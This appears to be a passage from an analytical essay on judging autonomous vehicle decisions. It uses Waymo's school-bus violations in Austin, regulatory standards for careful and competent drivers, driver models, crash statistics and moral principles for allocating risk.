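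A judge has to use the limits of the system's operating domain that applied when the decision was made. If a company could change them afterwards, it could claim that any embarrassing decision fell outside them. Leaving the domain also doesn't excuse what the system does next. For example, an autonomous taxi caught in a sudden storm should detect that it has left its domain and find a safe place to stop.

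### When the decision began

Suppose a taxi is passing a row of parked cars at 30 miles an hour when a child steps out ten metres ahead. It brakes instantly, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. It needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 14 miles an hour. At 20 miles an hour, it would have stopped in less than 6 metres. Whether the taxi decided well depends on when the decision began: braking was the best option if it began when the child appeared, but driving at 30 was a bad decision if it began when the taxi entered a street full of schoolchildren. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into a collision in Santa Monica, which covers whether the car was driving cautiously enough near a school.

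A workable rule is to begin the statement of conditions at the first moment when the system had information that should have changed what it did. In the example, that might be when the car's cameras picked up a school sign and children on the pavement. The judge could go back further, to the choice of route or to the morning when the company sent the car out. The company's earlier choices also matter, but they are separate decisions by a different decision maker, and each needs its own statement.

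### A school bus in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo taxi that did not stay stopped for a school bus.

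At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the taxi. The taxi sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for the answer, another car overtook it and passed the bus. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus altogether, and none crashed.

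| Part of the statement | The taxi on East Oltorf Street | A change that could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, and a remote worker's "No" | A lorry hid the lights and the arms from the taxi's cameras |
| Options | Stay stopped, ask again, or pass | Staying would have blocked an ambulance |
| Authority | The law required the taxi to stay, and a remote worker could not waive the law | A police officer waved the taxi through |
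| Operational design domain | A 35 mph street on a clear, dry morning | Waymo had excluded school bus routes at pick-up times |
| Start of the decision | The arrival of the worker's answer | The judge starts with Waymo's choice to run taxis at pick-up times |

Passing the bus was unlawful, and anyone who knew all the facts would have stayed put. It is harder to say whether the decision was bad given the evidence the taxi had. The taxi was right to stop and ask, and people often act reasonably on a colleague's word. But it asked because its cameras had given it some reason to think the signals were active, and it still had that reason after the answer came back "No".

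Suppose the taxi's own cameras put the chance of active signals at 80 per cent, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 encounters like this, 800 would involve active signals. Workers would wrongly answer "No" in 16 of those and correctly answer "No" in 196 of the other 200. About one "No" in thirteen would therefore send the taxi past a bus that was loading children. If the cameras had put the chance at only 20 per cent, the figure would be about one in 200. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't include the real numbers, but even one in 200 seems too high when the taxi could have waited for the arms to fold.

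The taxi could also have asked again. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* puts the typical one-way delay between a car and its American remote staff at about 150 milliseconds, so a second question would have taken little more than the worker's time. The question itself may have been part of the problem, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off, and the taxi needed to know which. Based on what the NTSB has released, the taxi probably made a bad decision. Evidence that its view of the bus was badly obstructed would be a reason to reconsider.

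### Whose decision it was

The remote worker gave the taxi false information about the bus, and the taxi drove past it. The taxi still made the decision, even though it waited for her answer and acted on it, because her answer was about the bus and not about whether to pass. A nurse who confirms a dose suggested by a hospital program decides that the patient should have it, so the program isn't autonomous. The worker's position was closer to that of a colleague who misreads a label aloud.

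Waymo says its remote staff give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey it had never used remote staff to drive its taxis on American roads. If Waymo is right, the taxi made the decision. A report from Markey's office also treats the automated system as responsible for the driving, but the office points out that every company it questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim.

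If the taxi could have rejected the worker's answer, it made a bad decision by accepting it. If its software had to accept the answer, the worker effectively made the decision, and Waymo's description is wrong about cases like this one. Waymo could find out which is true by replaying the recording with the same answer and increasingly clear views of the stop arms. If the taxi drives off every time, the answer alone determines what it does. Either way, Waymo is responsible for the arrangement because it wrote the question and chose how much weight to give the answer.

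Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, would put less effort into separating the car's part in a mistake from the remote assistant's. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the car and its assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. That is surely the right test for a regulator deciding whether to allow the service. Someone who wants to prevent the next mistake still has to separate the two, because the remedy could be better training for the assistants, a clearer question from the car, or a car that stays stopped while it can see a stop arm.

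### The recall and the later incidents

Waymo's trouble with school buses had started months before. NHTSA opened the first federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October 2025 after media reports. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it submitted that December to recall 3,067 vehicles. Its taxis are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. Some taxis that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and each, in the report's words, "reasoned that it should proceed".

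In these cases the taxi incorrectly determined that it was in the bus's way and also gave the wrong duty priority. Even if it had been in the way, it should have stayed where it was until the arms folded. Waymo changed the software so that moving out of the way no longer took priority over staying put, and finished installing the change on 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The taxi on East Oltorf Street passed its bus eight weeks after that, apparently for a different reason, since it had relied on a remote worker's answer.

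Meanwhile, Waymo had to decide whether to suspend service after the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes and asked it to stop running taxis while pupils were being picked up or dropped off. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said on 5 December that it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend the service. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating once there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic law, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars instead of suspending service.

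Whether Waymo was right to keep operating depends on when it made that choice. In early December it had a new fix that had passed the company's own checks, so there was a case for continuing, although pausing for a few hours on school days would have been safer. By mid-January, after illegal passes on the 12th and 14th, it had reason to doubt that the problem was over. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports another pass on 25 March, while children were boarding. If a company keeps making the same choice as the evidence against it grows, each decision is worse than the last, even if no child is ever hurt.

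On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes investigators' statement in the agency's filing that most of the incidents came after the date of the remedy. The investigators have not yet concluded that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the same filing, adds that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential.

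"A majority" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the fix, and the query came almost a year later. If taxis had passed ten buses in those two months and fifteen in the following year, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. NHTSA has established that the fix did not end the problem. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete count, since the first pass that Waymo traced to the original fault, in September 2025, did not lead to one.

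### Conditions as assumptions in a proof

Some engineers turn a statement of conditions into the assumptions of a mathematical proof. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) did this for a program that chooses between plans, with unmanned aircraft as examples. The program stores its beliefs as explicit statements. Each plan comes with a list of the ethical principles it would break, and people rank those principles by seriousness. The program picks a plan that breaks none of them if it can, and otherwise the least unethical plan available. A model checker, software that examines every possible run of a program, then confirms that the program always chooses this way given its beliefs.

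Such a proof might cover an aircraft that is running out of fuel and can land in a meadow, on a road, or in a field crossed by power lines. The ranking lists endangering people as worst, followed by cutting the power supply and then breaking the rules of the air. Landing on the road would break the rules of the air, and landing in the field would cut the power. For each site, the aircraft may believe either that people are there or that the site is empty, which gives eight combinations of beliefs.

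The aircraft should land in the meadow in the four combinations where it believes the meadow is empty. In two more, it believes there are people in the meadow but none on the road, so it should choose the road. If it believes that only the field is empty, it should land there and accept the power cut. If it believes there are people everywhere, every plan breaks the most serious principle, and it should choose the meadow because landing there breaks no other principle. The checker confirms that the program chooses correctly in all eight combinations. This is a stronger check than a test flight, which might cover only one or two of them.

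The proof does not show that the beliefs are true. If the camera misses a family having a picnic in the meadow, the aircraft will land on them and the proof will still be valid. The list of plans may also have left out a disused airstrip nearby. The ranking could be wrong, and so could the description of a plan, for instance if the power lines supply a hospital and cutting them would endanger people. The proof also does not show that the aircraft can carry out the landing it has chosen. A judge still has to check all of these against the facts.

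The Austin taxi could have passed a proof of this kind. Once it believed that there were no active signals, passing the bus broke none of its rules. Its mistake came earlier, when it formed that belief from a remote worker's "No". Engineers could try to prove something more useful, such as that the taxi never moves off while its cameras report an extended stop arm, whatever anyone tells it. That would have covered the Austin case only if the cameras reported the arm.

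A fixed ranking is also questionable in some cases. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits set by law and safety, and soft ethics, the acceptable choices within those limits. For a drone that monitors the environment, for example, the airspace rules are fixed, but how far it may disturb wildlife depends on the season, the place and what local people think. They propose that designers specify how a system should learn and update such preferences instead of fixing the preferences themselves. This is a research programme, and they have not yet built such a system. Stopping for a school bus belongs to hard ethics, so a taxi should not treat it as negotiable. For the drone, though, a statement of conditions would need to record whose preferences it was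 following at the time.

### Testing across many conditions

Most learned systems have no neat list of beliefs and plans for a model checker to examine, but a tester can still put them in different situations and see what they do. *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, 2023) proposes that anyone with a stake in a system, such as a resident, patient or passenger, should be able to test it against their own ethical rules. A program generates scenarios and runs the system through them. A second program, called a test oracle, compares each of the system's choices with the best one available under those rules. The choice passes if it falls short of the best by no more than a set tolerance.

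In their example, a car is in the way of an ambulance. One stakeholder's rules assign −2 to hitting a person, −1 to failing to give way to the ambulance and −0.5 to damaging another car. If the car blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car, it fails, because it chose an action worth −1 when one worth −0.5 was available. If the car could only give way by hitting a person, blocking the ambulance is the best option, and the car passes. The same action gets opposite verdicts because one condition, what the car would have to hit to give way, has changed.

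The tolerance matters as much as the values. If the stakeholder had set it at 0.6, blocking the ambulance to save some paintwork would also have passed. Stakeholders therefore review a sample of the results and mark the verdicts they disagree with, and the program adjusts its model of their rules to match. The process ends when they agree with the verdicts, even if the system is still failing many of the tests. Different groups may end up with different models, which Akintunde and colleagues see as a starting point for discussion. Their paper is an initial proposal without experimental results, so it is still unclear how well the adjustment works when people's judgements are inconsistent.

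The scenario generator searches for cases where rules conflict or that are likely to expose a fault quickly. For the school bus, a tester could keep the flashing lights and extended stop arms the same and vary the remote worker's answer, the behaviour of other drivers and the taxi's view. Waymo's engineers could have tested a wrong answer before January 2026. If the taxi stays put after "Yes" and drives off after "No", with the stop arms in plain view both times, it is not checking the answer against its sensor data.

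## Comparing the system with a human in the same position

Once a judge has written down the conditions, they can ask what a person would have done in them, but the answer depends on the person. A tired commuter, a driving examiner and someone who never takes her eyes off the road would respond differently to a child at the kerb, and a self-driving taxi might do better than the commuter but worse than the examiner. The comparison also has two uses that are easy to confuse. A regulator compares a whole fleet with human drivers to decide whether to allow it on the road, while an investigator compares one decision with what a human would have done at the same moment, so a standard that suits the regulator may be wrong for the investigator.

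### Four candidate drivers

Statisticians work out the average driver's record by dividing a country's collisions by the miles its people drive. The argument for comparing driverless taxis with this average is that fewer people get hurt if the taxis crash less per mile than the driving they replace. But the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while reading their messages. Suppose 95 drivers out of 100 have two collisions per million miles and the other five, who drive just as far but often drunk, have thirty. The average is 3.4. A taxi with three collisions per million miles beats that average but crashes 50 per cent more often than 95 of the 100 drivers.

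A second candidate is the driver who is never at fault in an accident. This standard is fairly easy to apply because insurers and courts already decide who was at fault. But it leaves out accidents that would have been someone else's fault, which good drivers also prevent. A taxi with a green light might meet this standard even if it made no effort to avoid a cyclist who had run the red, although most drivers would have braked.

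British courts already judge motorists accused of careless driving against the standard of a careful and competent driver. Such a driver is sober, watches the road and leaves room for other people's mistakes, braking for a cyclist even when a collision would be the cyclist's fault. Jurors and driving examiners can recognise careful and competent drivers, but nobody publishes their collision rate, because police records don't separate them from other drivers.

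The ideal attentive driver is a modelled person who is never tired, impaired or distracted. Engineers can simulate any crash with this driver and get an exact answer about how the driver would have fared. The model still has human reflexes, so it is ideal only in its attention. The answer also depends on the numbers the engineers chose.

The comparison depends on the vehicle as well as the driver. Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests cars for insurers, wants to compare self-driving cars with a competent human in a car that has the most advanced driver assistance available. Others would compare a driverless bus with ordinary buses, which are much safer than cars. If a robotaxi company draws most of its passengers from buses, the roads could become more dangerous even if its taxis are safer than the average car.

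### The British standard

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise governments on law reform, asked the public and industry about the first three of these drivers for their joint report of January 2022. Of the 89 respondents, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred the competent and careful driver, and 5 preferred the driver who causes no at-fault accidents. The other 38 wanted a modified test or something else. The Institute of Highway Engineers, for example, asked for at least 75 per cent fewer casualties per kilometre on the same kinds of road, and Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested starting at 5 to 10 per cent better than humans and raising the requirement over time.

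Developers mostly argued against a high initial safety bar, because it would keep safer cars off the road. The Law Commissions pointed out that a low bar could mean accepting crashes that society treats as crimes when humans cause them. A drunk driver who kills someone often goes to prison, but if self-driving cars only had to match the average human driver, an occasional crash of the same kind would be an acceptable part of the scheme. The Commissions concluded that choosing the level was a political decision for ministers, and recommended that the government publish a standard for measuring safety, including a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain.

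Parliament settled part of the question in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without them. Only the second aim covers bus passengers who switch to robotaxis. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, even if it could still commit one.

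The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published on 17 June, contains the draft statement. It sets the level at equivalent to careful and competent drivers, as a minimum, and lists ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of itself at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
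5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within its design limits
10. take account of the territory where it operates.

The tenth principle also applies to comparisons with people. The human data should come from similar places and circumstances and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A company couldn't satisfy the principle by showing that its cars are safer than the average driver in Arizona.

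Some respondents had asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport chose a standard based on behaviour instead, mainly because it has to authorise a vehicle before it can count that vehicle's crashes. Britain has no large self-driving fleets, and its trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the near future. Risk also varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Inspectors can test behaviour before launch, in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for motorway systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

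How a car behaves is a sensible basis for deciding whether to allow it on the road. The Department also reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. This inference is weaker for a machine than for a person. When a learner passes her driving test, the examiner can assume that she will still recognise a white lorry next week. A machine may drive well for an hour and then miss something any sober person would notice, and only the fleet's record in service can show how often that happens.

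The Law Commissions expected their standard to be used mainly at this later stage. The Act requires the government to monitor the fleet and report every year, but the draft adds no numerical threshold. Suppose serious injuries per mile are 10 per cent below the average driver's. A minister could call this a success, since the average has improved, or a failure, since careful drivers probably do much better than that. A figure agreed in advance would prevent this argument, and the government could add one once it has enough data.

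The sixth principle also needs tighter wording, because telling vehicles to avoid any "disproportionate increase" in risk to a group of road users seems to allow a proportionate one. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, counted 3,147 deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in 2019, and 575 among people in cars. If self-driving cars halved casualties among people in cars but raised those among the other groups by 5 per cent, there would be about 130 fewer casualties overall, but about 157 more among people outside cars. The Law Commissions expected the standard to protect existing groups from greater risks than they face now, which would rule out such a trade-off. The Department says it shares that aim, so the principle should state it.

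The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would present the final statement for approval in 2027. Ministers cannot use the Act's power to authorise vehicles until both Houses approve the statement.

### The United Nations regulation

Britain's choice of level partly follows international rules. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that its system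 is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The regulations set no fixed test procedures.

News reports that the rules were adopted are only partly true. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports two votes on identical rules. One was under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, which accept each other's vehicle approvals. The other was under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, where the United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries in favour. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, parties to the 1958 agreement have until 30 January 2027 to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, which means at least 13 objections if there are still 62 parties. That looks unlikely, because the countries that voted in June were unanimous.

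The regulation treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept", so each manufacturer has to decide what such a driver would do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed guidance on 31 May 2026 under which manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept and allow for national differences. They could compare the system with a reference driver (a model or a set of human data) or assess its behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a revised proposal that lets them combine the two methods, with neither presumed to be better. Two companies could therefore both claim to match a competent and careful driver but mean different things, so an investigator should ask for a company's definition before accepting its claim.

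### Turning a driver into numbers

UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021 for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, judges the system against a reference driver. It requires the system to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes how the regulation uses two driver models to separate preventable events from unpreventable ones. The models cover another car cutting in, a car ahead pulling out and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking. If the modelled driver would have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too.

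The first model treats a driver's response as a series of delays. When another car cuts in, timing starts once that car has moved 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, because ordinary drivers wander by less than that. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The model uses the 37.5-centimetre threshold to define what is foreseeable and the other values to define what is preventable.

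Suppose a system is driving at 60 miles an hour when a car doing 40 starts to move into its lane. The gap closes by 8.9 metres every second. It shrinks by about 10 metres before the modelled driver touches the brake, 5 more while the braking builds up and 3 more before the speeds match. She needs about 18 metres altogether, so the regulation's model would class a cut-in at 25 metres as preventable and one at 14 metres as unpreventable. But a system that began to brake after 0.2 seconds would need less than 10 metres. At 14 metres it could avoid a crash that the model classes as unpreventable, so the test would pass a system that wasted half a second. The model also takes the speed of 60 as given, even if the system should already have slowed down for merging traffic.

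The second model rates how dangerous a situation is and can start to brake gently before it becomes an emergency. This is closer to how good drivers behave, but it makes the result of the comparison depend on how the model measures danger.

Waymo's model of an attentive driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The modelled driver starts to respond when another road user stops moving as expected, so the response is quick when a car suddenly swerves and slower when one gradually drifts. In 2022 Waymo published simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which either NIEON or Waymo's software replaced the driver who had to respond to the danger. NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 per cent. The company's claim that an attentive driver would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 miles an hour is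 based on the same kind of model.

A driver model is useful only if it behaves like the person it represents. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared both of Regulation 157's models with real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in, recorded by an American study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors. They removed each human driver's response from the recording and simulated what each model would have done.

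One model generally braked later than the people did and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other generally braked much earlier than the people, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the models need substantial improvement, including better estimates of how urgent a situation is, before regulators rely on them.

The choice of near-crashes may explain part of the first result. Every driver in the sample had avoided a collision, so it left out drivers who reacted too late, and the rest would tend to look quick. That can't explain why the other model braked even earlier than these drivers did. The volunteers were also ordinary drivers, not selected for care or competence, which makes it more worrying that a supposedly careful and competent model crashed where they did not. A regulator who used the late model would excuse crashes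 that ordinary people avoid, and one who used the early model might blame a system for crashes that good drivers couldn't have prevented.

The description of the event also affects the result. Testers often reduce a recorded cut-in to a few numbers, such as the gap, the speeds and how fast the other car moved sideways. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared driver models in recorded events and in simplified versions of the same events. The effect of simplifying depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the test criteria. Simplifying can matter because a real driver may drift towards the line, hesitate and then change lanes, and a smooth curve through the same points removes the hesitation that would have warned a good driver. When a fraction of a second could change the verdict, an investigator should run the model on the recording itself.

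Even a perfect model of emergency braking would cover only a small part of good driving. A taxi could follow cyclists too closely all afternoon without a collision, but an examiner would fail it. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise virtual tests for concentrating on collision avoidance. They outline a framework that assesses wider driving behaviour, in single scenarios and across many, so that a regulator could also use it after a system is in service.

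### Counting crashes

A fleet's crash record avoids the difficulties of modelling because it consists of things that happened, but serious crashes are rare. Suppose a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. American drivers have somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles. To show a rate below one per 100 million, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, or about 474 million with one death.

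Britain's safer roads make the task harder. The Law Commissions note that some American states and European countries have road death rates over four times Britain's. To show that a fleet beats a quarter of a given death rate, a company needs four times the distance, or 1.2 billion miles without a death. A small improvement is harder still to detect, because a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers will also kill people, and it takes many deaths to distinguish two similar rates. The Law Commissions cite calculations by the RAND Corporation and Mobileye that such comparisons require billions of miles, with RAND's estimate at 8.8 billion.

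Waymo has the best-known record. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Waymo calculated that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It also reported 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The distance is too short to show much about deaths, because an ordinary American driver would have a better than even chance of covering it without a fatal crash. It provides much better evidence about injuries, which are far more common.

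A second study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than with human drivers. The taxis had two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. Because two is a small number, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 claims over that distance, by the same method as before, but that is still less than a quarter of 26. The reductions were almost as large when the study compared the taxis with recent cars that had driver assistance, which partly answers Thatcham's objection.

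Both studies used Waymo's data, and Waymo employees helped write them. Peer reviewers can check a study's method, but they can't easily discover a crash missing from the data. The Department for Transport warns that results from one American operator may not apply to other companies or to Britain. In the department's 2026 summary of responses to its call for evidence, some respondents said that human crash statistics are not specific to the conditions in which a self-driving car operates. Others said that the approval process relies too much on manufacturers' own safety cases, and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines.

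The comparison is mostly with average drivers, whereas the British standard is the higher one of a careful and competent driver. The difference in crash rates looks large enough for this not to matter much. If careful and competent drivers had 40 per cent fewer serious crashes than average, a fleet with 85 per cent fewer than average would still have 75 per cent fewer than the careful drivers. On the same assumption, a fleet with only 30 per cent fewer than average would be safer than the average driver but fail the British standard.

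A crash record can also miss bad decisions. The software that led Waymo's taxis to pass stopped school buses dates from August 2025, after both studies had ended. The company knew of no collisions the software had caused, so even a perfect count of injuries would not have revealed the problem. A regulator therefore also needs to count near misses and illegal manoeuvres, and to start a new count when an update substantially changes how the cars behave.

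### Whether a human is the right measure

Many people think an autonomous system should do better than even a careful human. Transport for London wants self-driving cars to be safer than a competent and careful driver and to keep improving, because it aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from the city's transport by 2041. Respondents to the Department's call for evidence pointed out that people expect far more of railways and airlines than of motorists. It is also odd to hold a machine to the same standard as a person when it has radar and doesn't need sleep.

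The best reply is that people would die while the government waited for safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars could take over a tenth of the driving in a country with 1,500 road deaths a year, and that this driving accounts for 150 of them. Cars that were 20 per cent safer than people would save 30 lives a year. If the government waited five years for cars that were 60 per cent safer, 150 people would die whom the earlier cars would have saved. Waiting helps only if early approval would leave the country stuck with the worse cars, either because companies stopped improving them or because a few terrible crashes turned the public against the technology. Reimer's rising standard would require companies to keep improving their cars, while letting the cars start saving lives at once. A public backlash is harder to rule out, which is a reason to set the first standard well above the average human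 driver.

Industry respondents also told the Department for Transport that nobody could define or measure a standard above careful and competent driving. This is a weak argument, because nobody has measured careful and competent driving either. A standard of twenty per cent fewer injuries than the average driver would be easier to check, since there are records of average drivers. With a modelled driver, an engineer can raise the standard by changing the 0.75-second delay to half a second. The Department argues more convincingly that a higher British standard would impose extra demands on companies that already meet the international one, and so delay the benefits.

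A regulator can reasonably accept a human minimum for these reasons, but they apply less to an investigator. The cut-in at 14 metres has already happened, and no benefits depend on excusing a system that could have braked in time. The careful and competent driver is still a useful minimum. If a system did worse than that driver would have, it probably made a bad decision, and the company should have to explain why. Even if it did as well, the investigator should still ask whether it had a better option.

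Other professions have found that comparison with a peer is not enough by itself. When lawyers ask whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, they usually ask how a reasonable military commander, rather than an ordinary citizen, would have weighed it. English courts traditionally excuse a doctor if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what she did. Like the British driving standard, both standards use someone with the relevant training, and both risk letting a profession excuse its own bad habits. To limit that risk, the House of Lords held in *Bolitho* (1997) that a judge may reject medical opinion that has no logical basis. Investigators of self-driving cars should keep the same power, particularly when the company under investigation wrote the model of the human driver.

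A system can behave like human drivers and still decide badly, because drivers have bad habits too. The Waymo taxi that passed a school bus in Austin did nothing unusual compared with the five other drivers who passed it. A careful and competent driver would have waited, because the law and the children's safety both required it. People use such a driver as the standard because she responds to reasons like these. Those reasons make her decision right, so a judge who knows them can sometimes see that even she would be wrong.

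Careful, competent drivers also differ on some choices. One gives a cyclist more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic, while another stays behind the cyclist and holds up an ambulance. A driving examiner would mark both for observation, speed and control, and might pass both, but those marks don't show whose risk a car should reduce first when it can't reduce everyone's.

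## Judging the options by moral principles

When a car can't lower everyone's risk at once, deciding whose risk to lower first takes a moral principle. Four kinds of principle come up repeatedly in arguments about autonomous systems. A system could aim for the least expected harm, protect whoever would be worst off, obey certain prohibitions even when breaking them would do more good, or act only in ways that its makers could justify to everyone affected.

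An invented emergency shows how much judgments based on different moral principles can differ. A driverless taxi with one passenger rounds a bend, and a cyclist is lying in its lane. The taxi can brake in a straight line, swerve left into a crash barrier and perhaps clip the cyclist, or swerve right onto the pavement, where a pedestrian is walking. The table gives each person's risk of serious injury. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the injuries are equally serious.

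| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1% | 9% | 0% | 10 | 9 |
| Swerve left | 6% | 6% | 0% | 12 | 6 |
| Mount the pavement | 1% | 1% | 7% | 9 | 7 |

### Four standards, three answers

Expected harm is the severity of each possible injury multiplied by its probability, added up over everyone at risk. In 1,000 emergencies like this one, braking would seriously injure about 100 people, swerving left 120 and mounting the pavement 90. Mounting the pavement is therefore the best option by this standard. The argument for the standard is that it counts everyone equally and leads to the fewest injuries. But the margin is small. If the pedestrian's true risk were 9 per cent instead of 7, braking would be better, and a taxi probably couldn't measure that difference in half a second. The total also doesn't show that 70 of the 90 people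 injured would be pedestrians, all of whom would have been safe if the taxi had stayed on the road.

Someone who gives priority to the worst-off person compares only the highest risk anyone faces under each option, and so prefers the left swerve. On this view, the person in most danger has the strongest claim to help, and small benefits to other people can't make up for ignoring her. Compared with braking, the left swerve would spare 30 cyclists in every 1,000 emergencies but injure 50 more passengers, so it would cause more injuries overall.

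A prohibition rules out some options but doesn't rank the rest. If the taxi may never shift danger onto someone who had no part in the situation, it can't mount the pavement, even though that would injure the fewest people. The judge still needs a second principle to choose between the other two options. Minimizing total harm favors braking, with a harm total of 10 against 12 for swerving left, while protecting the worst-placed person favors swerving left.

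Prohibitions are useful because people can rely on them. A pedestrian can stop watching the traffic only if cars stay off the pavement even when mounting it would bring some benefit. But an absolute ban is hard to defend. If braking exposed the cyclist to a 90 per cent risk and mounting the pavement exposed the pedestrian to a 0.1 per cent risk, hardly anyone would want the taxi to brake. Every car that drives past a pavement already puts the people on it in some danger. So the ban needs a risk threshold, and whoever sets it has to explain why a benefit can justify a risk just below the threshold but not one just above.

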